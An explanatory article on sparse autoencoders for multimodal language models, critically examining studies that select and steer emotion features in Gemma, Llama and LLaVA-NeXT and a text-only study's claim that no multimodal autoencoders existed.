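# Sparse autoencoders for multimodal language models, and testing emotion representations beyond text

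## What a sparse autoencoder does and how a language model takes in images and sound

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one. It represents each snapshot of that activity as a few active features from a very large set, and researchers then try to label each feature with what it responds to, such as French text, legal citations or grief. The technique was developed for language models on text, but many current models also take in images, audio and video. A feature that responds to written sadness might also respond to a weeping face or a breaking voice. Judging whether it does requires knowing what an SAE computes and how images and sound enter a language model.

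### Activations and the residual stream

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Nearly all such models are transformers: a stack of layers that update these vectors one after another. The numbers that arise inside the model on a given input are its activations. Each token position has one running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write layer ℓ as two additions:

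$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$. Attention moves information between token positions, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms each position separately. Each layer adds its output to the stream, so the stream at any depth is the starting vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. This makes it a convenient place to look for information the model has computed about its input.

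Reading such a vector number by number mostly fails. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a single neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. There is even less reason to read the residual stream number by number. As Barez and colleagues point out, no operation in it singles out the individual axes, so a meaningful direction there can point anywhere.

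The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated this in tiny networks trained on synthetic data, for instance with five features in two dimensions. Superposition appears when each feature is rarely present. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates the idea with colours. If red has one axis and blue the other, purple is the point (1, 1), so two dimensions represent three colours.

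Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, and polysemantic neurons do not prove it. Bricken and colleagues describe a single on-off neuron that has to help predict four mutually exclusive outcomes. The prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for only one outcome and about 0.7 if it fires for two, so training favours a polysemantic neuron even without superposition.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

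An SAE assumes that an activation vector $x$ is roughly a weighted sum of a few directions out of many. Bricken and colleagues write this as

$$x \approx \hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is a direction of length 1, $f_i(x)$ is the strength of that direction on this input, and $b$ is a fixed offset. The full set of directions is the dictionary. One entry, with its direction and its strength on each input, is a feature. The encoder computes the strengths:

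$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b) + b_e\big)$$

where $W_e$ is a learned matrix, $b_e$ a learned set of offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder is the weighted sum above. Training adjusts both to make the following loss small over very many activations:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The second is a sparsity penalty, $\lambda$ times the sum of the feature strengths. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, replaced the penalty with a top-k rule, under which the encoder keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero.

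In this invented example, a model's residual stream has three numbers and its SAE has five features. On one token, the activation is (1.6, 1.3, 3.0). To keep the arithmetic short, all offsets are zero and the encoder uses the decoder's directions, so a feature's raw score is the dot product of the activation and the feature's direction. The top-k rule uses k = 2.

| Feature | Direction | Raw score | Strength after top-2 |
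|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 1.6 | 0 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | 1.3 | 0 |
| 3 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 4 | (0, 0, 1) | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 5 | (0, 0.6, −0.8) | −1.62 | 0 |

The decoder adds 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) and 3.0 × (0, 0, 1) to get (1.2, 1.6, 3.0). The original minus this rebuilt vector is (0.4, −0.3, 0). The squared error is 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25, which is about 2% of the original's squared length of 13.25.

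Features 1, 2 and 4 at strengths 1.6, 1.3 and 3.0 would have rebuilt the vector exactly. Under the penalty version of the loss, the choice between this description and the two-feature one depends on the penalty weight $\lambda$. At $\lambda$ = 0.1 the exact description has the lower loss (0.59 against 0.75), but at $\lambda$ = 0.5 the two-feature description does (2.75 against 2.95). Neither description is the true content of the vector in any strong sense. Barez and colleagues advise treating an SAE's output as one valid approximate decomposition among several.

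As a side effect, the penalty shrinks feature strengths. At $\lambda$ = 0.5, the SAE gives feature 4 a strength of 2.75 instead of the accurate 3.0 because doing so lowers its loss. Gao and colleagues list this shrinkage among their reasons for preferring top-k.

Real dictionaries are much larger. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) uses an SAE for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B that has 65,536 features for a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, and Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4. They normalise reconstruction error by dividing it by the error of always guessing the average activation. They also put the rebuilt vectors back into the running model and measured how much worse it predicted text. With the 16-million-feature SAE in place, GPT-4 predicted about as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute. A more common measure compares the drop in prediction quality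 with the drop from setting the activations to zero, and the same SAE scores 98.2% on it. Gao and colleagues distrust that measure because zeroing the residual stream is so destructive that even a poor SAE looks good by comparison. I think the 10% figure is more useful because it shows that a good deal of what the model uses stays in the error. The absence of an emotion feature from a dictionary is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the concept.

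Two further weaknesses affect any claim about a single feature. The first is that when researchers train the same SAE twice from different random starting points, often fewer than half of the features recur, according to Barez and colleagues. Frequent and clear features tend to recur, while rare ones vary. The second is absorption, where a narrow feature activates in place of a general one on some of the inputs the general one should cover. In their example, a feature for words that start with S doesn't activate on the word "short" because a separate feature for "short" activates instead. A general sadness feature could fail to activate on input about a funeral for the same reason.

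### Labelling a feature and steering with it

Training a sparse autoencoder gives each feature a direction but no label. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes two main ways to find one. The first is to collect the texts on which the feature is strongest and look for what they have in common. The second is to compare the feature's direction with the model's output vocabulary and list the words that the feature makes more likely.

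Labels based on the examples that activate a feature most strongly tend to be too broad. Gao and colleagues cite a feature that activates at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An automated grader gives the label "stop" a high score, although the feature doesn't activate on most uses of the word. The choice of examples matters as much, because text examples alone don't show how a feature responds to images.

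Steering tests whether a feature affects what the model does. The experimenter either adds a direction to the activations, which doesn't require an SAE, or fixes a feature's strength, and then watches how the output changes. In the toy model, suppose feature 3 is labeled "grief". Fixing its strength at 6.0 instead of 2.0 changes the rebuilt vector to (3.6, 4.8, 3.0), which goes to the next layer. Adding 4.0 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) to the original activation gives (4.0, 4.5, 3.0). The two results differ by exactly the reconstruction error, so swapping in the rebuilt vector changes more than the feature of interest.

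Barez and colleagues propose three checks on a feature's causal role: whether removing it removes the concept from the model's responses, whether activating it alone produces the concept, and whether its effect matches its label without introducing other concepts. For example, a "grief" feature can pass the first check but fail the third if it also makes every answer longer.

### From a picture or a sound to tokens

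LLaVA, an open model that answers questions about images, takes in an image by the usual method, which *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes in three stages. A vision encoder from a model called CLIP converts the image into a set of vectors, one for each small patch. A connector then projects these vectors into the space of the language model's word vectors. The language model receives the resulting image tokens along with the text tokens and writes its answer.

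The version of CLIP in that paper takes images 336 pixels wide and cuts them into squares 14 pixels wide, which makes 24 × 24 = 576 patches. Other connectors compress the image more, such as the one in InstructBLIP, another image-and-text model, which passes on only 32 image tokens. Each image token has its own residual stream and goes through the same layers as words do, so an SAE can read image positions the same way it reads word positions.

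Image tokens are still not equivalent to words. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) found that about 40% of them stay nearly the same whatever the picture shows, while the other 60% carry the information specific to the image. Averaging a feature's strength over all image tokens therefore includes many positions that carry little or no information about the scene.

The LLaVA design uses late fusion, meaning that the language model was trained on text alone before being connected to an image encoder. Native multimodal models learn from all their input types from the start. Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, trained 457 models and found no inherent advantage for late fusion over designs without an image encoder. In one such design, from *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026), a single projection layer turns image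 patches into vectors and the transformer does all further processing. *More Than Seeing* (2026) describes models that process patches and text in one sequence but learn only from predicting the text.

"Early fusion" has two meanings. Shukor and colleagues use it for models with no image encoder, while *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) uses it for training on visual data from the start, and gives Kimi K2.5, Llama 4 and Gemini as examples. The distinction matters for SAEs because a model without an image encoder has only the main transformer to study. Joint training might also make shared image-and-text features more likely, but the design alone does not establish that.

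Sound can enter the model in similar ways. An audio encoder can turn short stretches of a recording into vectors, which a connector passes to the language model. Or a codec can convert the recording into a sequence of discrete codes that the model handles much like words. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) lists codecs in use, including Mimi, SpeechTokenizer and Encodec. If a system instead transcribes speech first and gives the model only the transcript, the tone of voice never reaches the residual stream, so an SAE can't find it there.

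CLIP as a whole is a joint embedding model. It maps images and captions into one vector space, and training pulls matching pairs together. It does not generate text. The literature often calls both CLIP and LLaVA, which contains part of CLIP, "vision-language models", so claims about what SAEs cover are easy to misread.

### Four meanings of "an SAE for a multimodal model"

An SAE on the vision encoder learns from activations before they reach the language model. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* describes such SAEs on several CLIP layers. The experimenters could make LLaVA write about a concept or leave it out by fixing one feature's strength across all the image tokens, without changing the language model. This is good evidence that a visual feature can influence text, but it cannot show that a feature found in text also responds to images, because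 text input never passes through the vision encoder.

An SAE on a joint embedding is trained on the space that text and images share at the end of a model such as CLIP. A researcher can run captions and pictures through the same dictionary and compare which features activate. CLIP doesn't generate text, so steering a written answer requires attaching another model.

The phrase can also refer to an SAE trained only on text, inside a language model that also accepts images. A researcher can run this SAE on image tokens, but it wasn't trained to reconstruct them. If a feature doesn't activate, the concept might be absent from the model's representation of the picture, or the SAE's dictionary might fit image tokens badly. Reconstruction error on those tokens helps distinguish the two explanations.

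Finally, an SAE can learn from the language model's activations on mixed inputs. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Large Multi-modal Models Can Interpret Features in Large Multi-modal Models*, trained one on images and text together at layer 25 of LLaVA-NeXT's language model. This is the most direct way to test whether one feature responds to both kinds of input, although joint training does not guarantee that any feature will.

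The distinction between text-trained and mixed-input SAEs is not always clear. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) starts with SAEs from a text-only language model and adapts them to its multimodal successor, using 50,000 image-question pairs. It trains one version on all tokens, one on image tokens and one on text tokens. The text-token version reconstructed its activations best and stayed closest to the original dictionary. However, its text tokens came after an image and could draw information from it through attention, so the activations it learned from could contain image information even though they came only from text positions.

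Whether an SAE for a multimodal language model exists therefore depends on which of these someone means. An SAE for CLIP does not count if they mean one inside a model that writes text, and a text-trained SAE inside such a model does not count if they mean one that learned from images.

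## The text-only emotion study and its claim that no multimodal autoencoders exist

In *Decoding and controlling emotion in LLMs through human-aligned representational geometry*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used SAE features to study how two text-only language models represent emotion in English and Chinese. They had posted a preprint in June 2025. In listing the study's limitations, they said they could not extend the findings to images or sound because there were no SAEs for multimodal language models. At least two other teams had already described such SAEs by then. The study is still a sensible starting point, but the value of testing its emotion features on a photograph or a voice depends on how well those features were selected.

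### How word associations select the features

The team worked with 26 emotion categories, ranging from anger, fear and joy to nostalgia, awkwardness and empathic pain. They used existing public SAEs for the instruction-tuned versions of Google's Gemma 2 9B and Meta's Llama 3 8B. For each model they took six SAEs, in two dictionary sizes at each of three depths (about a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the model). The Llama SAEs may fit a little less well than they should, because the SAE release that the preprint cites is for Llama 3.1 8B.

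The team used human word associations to find the features for each emotion. In the Small World of Words project, participants read a cue word and give three words it brings to mind. For joy, the team collected every word participants gave in response to "joy" and every cue that made someone answer "joy". The sets for each emotion averaged about 290 words in English and 241 in Chinese.

They then ran each word through the language model and recorded the strength of every feature in the dictionary, producing one list of numbers per word. They compared the list for each emotion's name with the lists for its associated words using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists have the same proportions and 0 when they share no active feature. The ten most similar words defined the emotion, and its "subspace" consists of every feature with a strength above zero on at least one of them. The team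 calls the 26 subspaces together the computational emotion space.

### Half of a dictionary counts as emotional

A feature qualifies if it is active at all on any of up to 260 words, and the team did not remove features that are just as active on neutral words. Even a feature that responds to nouns, or to the first word of any text, would qualify. The counts for the smaller dictionary at each depth, with percentages calculated from them, are as follows.

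| Model and layer | Dictionary | English space | Chinese space | In both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 9 | 16,384 | 8,249 (50%) | 7,947 (49%) | 5,662 (35%) |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 16,384 | 4,595 (28%) | 3,789 (23%) | 2,899 (18%) |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 31 | 16,384 | 2,437 (15%) | 1,252 (8%) | 754 (5%) |
| Llama 3 8B, layer 7 | 32,768 | 10,573 (32%) | 11,723 (36%) | 7,860 (24%) |
| Llama 3 8B, layer 15 | 32,768 | 7,796 (24%) | 9,628 (29%) | 5,089 (16%) |
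| Llama 3 8B, layer 23 | 32,768 | 3,790 (12%) | 4,799 (15%) | 1,765 (5%) |

Emotion is unlikely to account for half of what Gemma represents at layer 9. The subspaces also overlap heavily. The average English subspace at that layer has 1,277 features, so the average selected feature appears in the subspaces of about four of the 26 emotions. Membership in the emotion space therefore shows only that a feature was active on some emotional words.

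The preprint gives two sizes for the larger Gemma dictionaries: 131,072 features in the methods and 32k in the supplementary tables. At layer 9, the English space from the larger dictionary has 17,252 features, which is 13% of the dictionary if the methods are correct and 53% if the tables are. The label in the tables seems more likely to be wrong, since the methods give an exact number.

The team treated the features found in both language spaces as candidates for language-independent emotional meaning. Random sets of 8,249 and 7,947 features from a dictionary of 16,384 would share about 4,000, so the observed overlap of 5,662 is only 1.4 times chance. The overlap of 754 at layer 31 is stronger, at about four times chance. Features that respond to almost any word could account for part of the overlap at either layer.

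### Predicting how people rate words

Wu and colleagues conclude that valence and arousal structure the emotion space. Part of their evidence comes from CEBRA, a method that trains a neural network to compress high-dimensional data. They used it to reduce the feature strengths of 9,215 English and 6,780 Chinese words to three dimensions, then correlated those dimensions with human ratings. They trained CEBRA with the emotion categories as labels, so some of the order in the compressed space comes from the human categories and not from the language model.

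In a simpler check, a classifier used the uncompressed features to assign each English word to one of 26 emotions. It was right 68% of the time with Gemma's smaller layer 9 dictionary and 39% of the time at layer 31. Random guessing would be right about 4% of the time if the emotions were equally common. The features therefore carry some information about emotion categories, at least for single words.

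For the main test, the team used 13,915 English words and 11,310 Chinese words that people had rated for valence and arousal. They trained a regression model made of many small decision trees to predict each rating from a word's feature strengths. They measured success by the correlation between predicted and actual ratings on words left out of training. They ran the test on three sets of features: the whole dictionary, the features in both language spaces, and the features in neither.

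The features in both spaces predicted ratings about as well as the whole dictionary did, and much better than the features in neither space. Valence was easier to predict than arousal. These patterns held for both models and across layers and dictionary sizes.

The comparison with the features in neither space is less informative than it looks. Gemma's smaller layer 9 dictionary has 5,850 of these features, all selected because they were silent on every word that defined the 26 emotions in both languages. Features that are rarely active on single words carry little information a regression can use, whatever it has to predict. A better control would apply the same selection rule to 26 unemotional concepts, such as tools or vegetables, and test whether those features predict valence any worse. None of the three sets is a control of this kind. There is also no comparison with the raw activations,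 so the results don't show that the SAE improved on the activations it started from.

The stronger result is that regression models trained on English words also predicted the ratings of Chinese words, and the reverse, though less accurately than within one language. English and Chinese use different scripts, so spelling cannot explain this. This is the closest the study comes to a test across kinds of input. But both languages reach the model as word tokens and images do not, so this result makes a feature shared with images more plausible but is not evidence for one.

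### Steering the emotion of the output

The steering experiments used far fewer features. For each emotion, the team put the feature strengths of its ten defining words in a table and applied non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates the table as a sum of a few recurring patterns. They kept the features that contributed most to the leading patterns. For fear in Gemma's layer 9, this reduced 986 features to 45. Across the six basic emotions (anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise), they kept an average of 40 features for Gemma and about 4 for Llama.

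They then summed the directions of the chosen features and added the sum to the residual stream at every token of the prompt:

$$T' = T + c \sum_{i=1}^{F} d_i$$

Here $T$ is the residual stream at one token, $F$ the number of chosen features, $d_i$ their directions and $c$ the steering factor. All the chosen features get equal weight, so the same factor adds vectors of different lengths in the two models. If the directions have length 1 and are roughly at right angles, a factor of 10 adds a vector of length about 63 for Gemma's 40 features and about 20 for Llama's four.

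To measure the effect of steering, the team picked the 400 English words with valence ratings closest to the average and asked each model to write a realistic sentence containing each word. A separate text classifier scored the sentences for the six basic emotions and neutrality. Without steering, most sentences were neutral. As the steering factor rose from 0 to 20 in steps of 5, the score for the target emotion rose steadily in both models, while the scores for other emotions and neutrality generally fell.

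This is good evidence that the chosen directions influence emotional wording. It does not show that each of the 40 features contributes, because the team always added them together. The team also tuned the number of features for each emotion, and the methods section does not mention a separate set of cue words for that tuning, so the measured effects may be somewhat overstated.

For the wider set of 26 emotions, the study gives examples rather than measurements. The team asked Gemma questions designed to evoke one emotion and steered the answer towards another. When steered towards anger, Gemma called a painting an insult instead of praising it. Other cases worked less well. A prize-winning scientist steered towards confusion expressed loneliness and pain, and a disappointed shopper steered towards amusement only hoped that the shop would restock. In the preprint, the team acknowledged that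 consistent control over all 26 emotions remains difficult, especially at high steering factors. The journal article's abstract is more confident and describes the features as controlling emotional tone "precisely and reliably".

### The claim that no multimodal SAEs existed

In the preprint's discussion, the team noted that people also convey emotion through facial expression and tone of voice, which models trained mostly on text never encounter. They wrote that the "current absence of SAEs for multimodal LLMs" limits how far the findings generalise beyond text.

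They cite two references for the claim that no multimodal autoencoders exist, and neither supports it. One is *AI Alignment: A Comprehensive Survey*, which Ji and colleagues posted in 2023. The other is Rosalind Picard's *Affective Computing: From Laughter to IEEE*, a 2010 article about the history of research on computers and emotion. Both are too old to show what existed in June 2025. Picard's article came out thirteen years before *Towards Monosemanticity*, and multimodal language models were still new when the alignment survey appeared. The team may have meant the references as general background.

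Zhang, Shen and colleagues described their SAE for LLaVA-NeXT in November 2024, seven months before the preprint. Another team described SAEs for multimodal language models in February 2025. The mistake probably isn't left over from an old draft, because the preprint cites a March 2025 paper on steering, so the team was still adding literature after both SAE papers had appeared. The claim is false even if only SAEs trained on mixed inputs count, because the LLaVA-NeXT SAE was trained on them.

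The study still faced a real practical limitation, because Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B accept only text and so gave its SAEs no image tokens to encode. The team also relied on public SAEs because training new ones takes a lot of computing power. The LLaVA-NeXT SAE covers a single layer, so they could not have used it to repeat their comparison of three depths and two dictionary sizes. They would also have had to select the emotion features again from scratch, since feature numbers don't correspond between dictionaries.

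An SAE was also not the only option. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) studied emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 with emotion vectors, which need no dictionary.

The journal version appeared in *Computers in Human Behavior*, volume 183. Its abstract covers the same two model families and languages, gives the same main conclusions, and does not mention multimodal models. Abstracts seldom list limitations, so the published article may still include the sentence about missing SAEs, but for now the claim can be attributed only to the preprint.

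### Selecting features by their effect

A later text-only study avoids much of the selection problem by choosing features based on how they affect the model's output. Shu, Singh and ElSherief (2026), in *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?*, gave language models short passages and had them name one of the six basic emotions. They kept a feature only if it changed an emotion's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. This left 264 features for Gemma 2 9B, whereas the word-association method had selected 8,249 from one layer of the instruction-tuned version of the same model.

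The current version covers seven models: two sizes of Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 8B, and both the pretrained and the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 4B and 12B. The researchers tested the selected features by ablating them, which means setting their strengths to zero. In one experiment they ablated an emotion's features in one layer and measured how far the score for that emotion fell. They then restored its features in the next layer to their original strengths and measured how much of the drop this reversed. The counts and effects below are averages over eleven combinations of model and SAE, and the recovery figures are averages over the seven models.

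| Emotion | Features selected | Effect per feature on the score | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 39.7 | 0.56 | 80% |
| Disgust | 71.5 | 0.28 | 65% |
| Fear | 33.6 | 1.04 | 91% |
| Joy | 56.1 | 0.51 | 80% |
| Sadness | 56.3 | 0.38 | 76% |
| Surprise | 34.1 | 1.10 | 77% |

Fear depends on few features with large effects, and most of its signal passes through the selected features of the next layer. Disgust depends on about twice as many features, each with about a quarter of the effect. Shu and colleagues say models so often miss disgust because its features often activate together with those for other emotions, and because anger features tend to overshadow them.

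The counts depend on the selection procedure here too. An earlier version of the paper, limited to three models, listed disgust among the emotions with the fewest features, while the current version lists it as the emotion with the most. The individual effects are weak in both versions, so that finding is safer than any count. In the earlier version, the researchers found no feature explicitly labeled as disgust. The features that raised the disgust score had labels such as negative sentiment and emotional turmoil, so searching a dictionary for the word "disgust" would have missed them.

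For steering, the researchers learned a multiplier for each selected feature from labelled examples and left the language model unchanged. They scored the results with F1, which for disgust, for example, combines the share of the model's "disgust" answers that are right with the share of disgust passages it finds. The maximum F1 is 1. Steering raised the average F1 over the six emotions from 0.60 to 0.70, with disgust rising from 0.42 to 0.68 and surprise from 0.32 to 0.47. Putting six worked examples in the prompt raised the average only to 0.66. On two other emotion datasets, steering gained about five points, while the worked examples gained nothing.

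A model could get such gains by recognizing words closely tied to one emotion. To check, the researchers removed every passage containing such words or word pairs and kept the multipliers unchanged. Steering still improved F1 by 0.08 to 0.13 in all seven models, and average scores on four tests of general ability stayed at 0.74. The method is less reliable when the prompt is reworded. With three other phrasings, six of the models still improved on average, but the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 12B fell from 0.64 to 0.61.

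Strengthening one emotion's features alone gave mixed results. In Gemma 2 2B, strongly boosting the disgust features at layer 24 raised F1 for disgust from 0.29 to 0.62. The same boost to the surprise features lowered F1 from 0.30 to 0.22 for surprise and from 0.56 to 0.48 for the other emotions. Strengthening features that affect the surprise score evidently does not make the model better at recognising surprise.

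The two studies also measure different abilities. Wu and colleagues steered the emotion a model expresses in its own writing, while Shu and colleagues steered the emotion a model attributes to someone else's writing. A feature could support one ability without the other, and recognizing emotion in text is closer to identifying it in a face or a voice than expressing it is. Four of the seven models in the later study are Gemma 3 models that accept images as well as text, but the researchers gave them only text.

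Even in text, one emotion word can cover several patterns of feature activation. When the researchers grouped passages by which disgust features they activated in Gemma 2 2B, one group was about physical contamination, such as eating a spoiled pistachio, and the other was about bad conduct, such as a fellow soldier's cruelty. A photograph can show spoiled food, but showing why someone's conduct is disgusting often takes a story. Some disgust features found in text might therefore activate on pictures while others don't.

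## Autoencoders trained inside image-and-text language models

Two SAE studies predate the emotion preprint. Zhang and colleagues studied LLaVA-NeXT, a later version of LLaVA. In *SAE-V*, Lou, Li and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on another version of LLaVA-NeXT and on Chameleon, a Meta model that converts images into discrete codes and processes them alongside words.

Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) later trained five SAEs on a third version of LLaVA-NeXT in *Line of Sight*. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) included exploratory experiments on LLaVA 1.5 in a broader study of vision models, *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* covers three further models. Lanza, Lee and Wermter (2026) searched an existing SAE for features that respond to both pictures and words in *Extraction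 and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models*.

These studies give strong evidence that researchers can train such SAEs, label many of the features and use some of them to change a model's answers. They give much weaker evidence that a feature means the same thing in a picture as in a sentence.

### What the dictionaries learned from

The table compares the SAEs for general-purpose models.

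| Study | Model | Layers | Features | Training data | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | LLaVA-NeXT 8B | 25 | 131,072 | About 779,000 samples from the model's own fine-tuning data, images and text together | Code and weights |
| Lou and colleagues | LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 16 | 65,536 | 100,000 samples of web text with images | Promised |
| Lou and colleagues | Chameleon 7B | 8 | 131,072 | Same | Promised |
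| Rajaram and colleagues | LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 8, 12, 16, 20, 24 | About 32,000 per layer | 1.5 billion tokens from captioned images, with image and text tokens balanced | Project repository |
| Olson and colleagues | LLaVA 1.5 | Connector output, layer 6, a middle layer | – | For the middle layer, activations while the model captions photographs | – |
| *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* | LLaVA-MORE, PaliGemma 2, InternVL3.5-2B | Many | About 1 million in total for LLaVA-MORE, 416,000 for PaliGemma 2 | 50,000 image-question pairs, text positions only in the main version | Project page |

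The three versions of LLaVA-NeXT contain different language models (Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B). For the SAEs trained on them, Zhang and colleagues set the number of features per token at 256, while the SAEs in *Line of Sight* use about 5 on average. A description with five features is easier to read but leaves more out.

The mix of image and text tokens also differs. Zhang and colleagues formatted each sample exactly as in LLaVA-NeXT's fine-tuning, where a single image takes up at least 576 tokens, often more than the question and answer combined. Rajaram and colleagues balanced image and text tokens because the features an SAE learns depend heavily on its training data. Without balancing, most of a dictionary's features could represent whichever kind of token is more common.

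### How much of the model's activity they capture

Rajaram and colleagues ran the most demanding test, putting the reconstructed activations back into LLaVA-NeXT while it answered questions about images. Accuracy on three benchmarks fell slightly when they replaced activations only at the image tokens, but it fell to near chance when they replaced them at every token, and the model no longer gave coherent responses. They attribute this to the training data, which is mostly captions with simple instructions and includes little resembling complex multiple-choice questions.

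The good result on image tokens may overstate how well the SAEs reconstruct them. In a separate experiment, the team set all the image tokens to zero at one layer at a time. After layer 12, this barely affected the coherence of the model's descriptions, which suggests that the text tokens already contained the necessary information from the image. Three of the five SAEs are at layers 16, 20 and 24, where even a poor reconstruction of the image tokens might do little harm.

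Lou and colleagues compared SAEs trained on mixed inputs with SAEs trained only on text. The mixed SAEs reconstructed multimodal activations better in every model they tested. The text-trained SAE failed on Chameleon, where it activated nearly 25,000 features per token, compared with 50 for the mixed SAE. The mixed SAE for LLaVA-NeXT even reconstructed activations better on Mistral 7B, the text-only model that LLaVA-NeXT started from. On LLaVA-NeXT, however, the mixed SAE used about twice as many features per token as the text-trained one (192.5 compared with 94.5). More active features make reconstruction easier, so the improvement there may not come entirely from training on images.

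Larger dictionaries did not clearly help. Lou and colleagues tried several sizes and found that only about 30,000 features were ever active during training, less than half of their smaller dictionary. Zhang and colleagues doubled theirs to 262,144 features and saw no drop in the training loss. The training data may not have been varied enough to use more features, or the training method may have left many unused, so neither result means that 30,000 features are enough to describe everything in a multimodal model.

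### Labelling features from pictures

Zhang and colleagues used a larger model, LLaVA-OV-72B, to label the features of the smaller one. For each feature, they averaged its strength over the 576 main tokens of each of 46,684 images and kept the five images with the highest averages. They blacked out the patches where the feature was inactive and prompted the larger model to describe what the remaining patches had in common, with the option of reporting no pattern.

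Averaging over the whole image favours pictures in which a concept fills the frame. This is a drawback for emotion, since a facial expression may cover only a few patches. The examples are chosen without using text, so the labels don't describe what makes the feature activate on words.

To check the labels, the team used an image segmentation program to outline what each label described. They compared the outline with the patches that activated the feature, dividing the area of overlap by the combined area. This ratio averaged 0.20, compared with 0.005 for randomly chosen images. The labels are therefore much better than chance, but the outlines match the patches only loosely. Human judges considered 75% of 60 sampled labels consistent with the highlighted patches, while GPT-4o accepted 89% of a larger sample. The main evaluation covered 5,000 features, about 4% of the dictionary.

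Lanza and colleagues relabelled the same 5,000 features, this time giving the larger model the question and answer that came with each picture. They then tested whether each label fit its own pictures better than the other labels did. When CLIP scored the fit, the correct label ranked in the top five 79% of the time, compared with 31% for the original method. The two methods scored almost the same on the original study's coarser test, which only compares pictures with categories such as "object" or "texture". The new method also produced far fewer labels based on pictures. The extra text probably makes the labels more specific, but it also means a label can come from the question instead of the picture.

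Labelling rates can be high with other designs. *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (2026) reports that more than 97% of active features received a label from images, text or both. That figure covers only the features the SAE learned, so it doesn't measure how many concepts the SAE missed.

In *Line of Sight*, human raters looked at the images and text that activated randomly chosen SAE features and neurons. Both were usually interpretable, and the features were only slightly easier to interpret. This weakens one of the main reasons for using an SAE, which is that single neurons are often polysemantic. Rajaram and colleagues conclude that neurons are a better guide to image information in this model than they are to text in language models.

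### Emotion features in LLaVA-NeXT

To find emotion features, Zhang and colleagues listed the features most active on a picture that represents an emotion, skipped some of the strongest, and examined between 30 and 100 of them. The strongest features mostly respond to colours, shapes and patterns that occur in many images. The feature they labelled "happy" ranked only 78th on its picture. They then chose promising features by hand and tested them by steering.

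The "happy" feature responds to scenes of joy and celebration. The team showed LLaVA-NeXT a joyful picture and asked about its feelings. The model normally answered that it does not experience emotions, but it expressed happiness when the feature was fixed at a high strength. A "sad" feature similarly made the model express sadness when they asked what it was feeling. These experiments show that a feature found with a picture can change the emotional content of a written answer, but they are not evidence that the model feels anything.

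A third feature responds to pictures of eating and to the word "hungry" when it appears in an image. With this feature fixed at 50, the model responded to a request for a story about Alice and Bob by writing one about greed. The team interprets this as a link between a visual action and a broader emotional concept that includes hunger and greed. But the word "hungry" reached the model as image tokens, so these responses show only that the feature responds to two visual forms of one idea. The steering result is the only evidence in this example that links the feature to ordinary text.

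These are individual demonstrations. The team gives no success rate for emotion and did not systematically measure whether the "happy" and "sad" features activate on written accounts of happiness or sadness.

In its one larger steering test, the team showed the model a blank white image, asked what it saw, and strengthened 100 object features one at a time. Only 11 changed the answer. The team suggests that steering depends heavily on the prompt and that other features may suppress the one being strengthened. For a selection of cases, GPT-4o scored the match between the steered output and the feature's label at 6.36 out of 10, against 2.02 for a random comparison. The two results are consistent if steering works well for a minority of features and does nothing for most.

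Some features had effects that did not match their labels. Strengthening a feature that responds to pictures of chairs produced a story about a chairman, and strengthening one for keys and keychains produced a story about developing analytics software. The chair result could reflect a link between the object and the English word "chair" that has little to do with the word's meaning. An emotion label taken from photographs could fail to match a feature's effects in the same way.

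Steering could also correct mistakes, though not often. In one case, LLaVA-NeXT wrongly identified a map as showing Bolivia. Strengthening a feature for the word "Barcelona" on street signs made the model attend more to the text in the image, which corrected the mistake. Across 100 examples from a benchmark of such errors, holding a single feature at a high value improved 9 answers, worsened 2 and left 89 unchanged.

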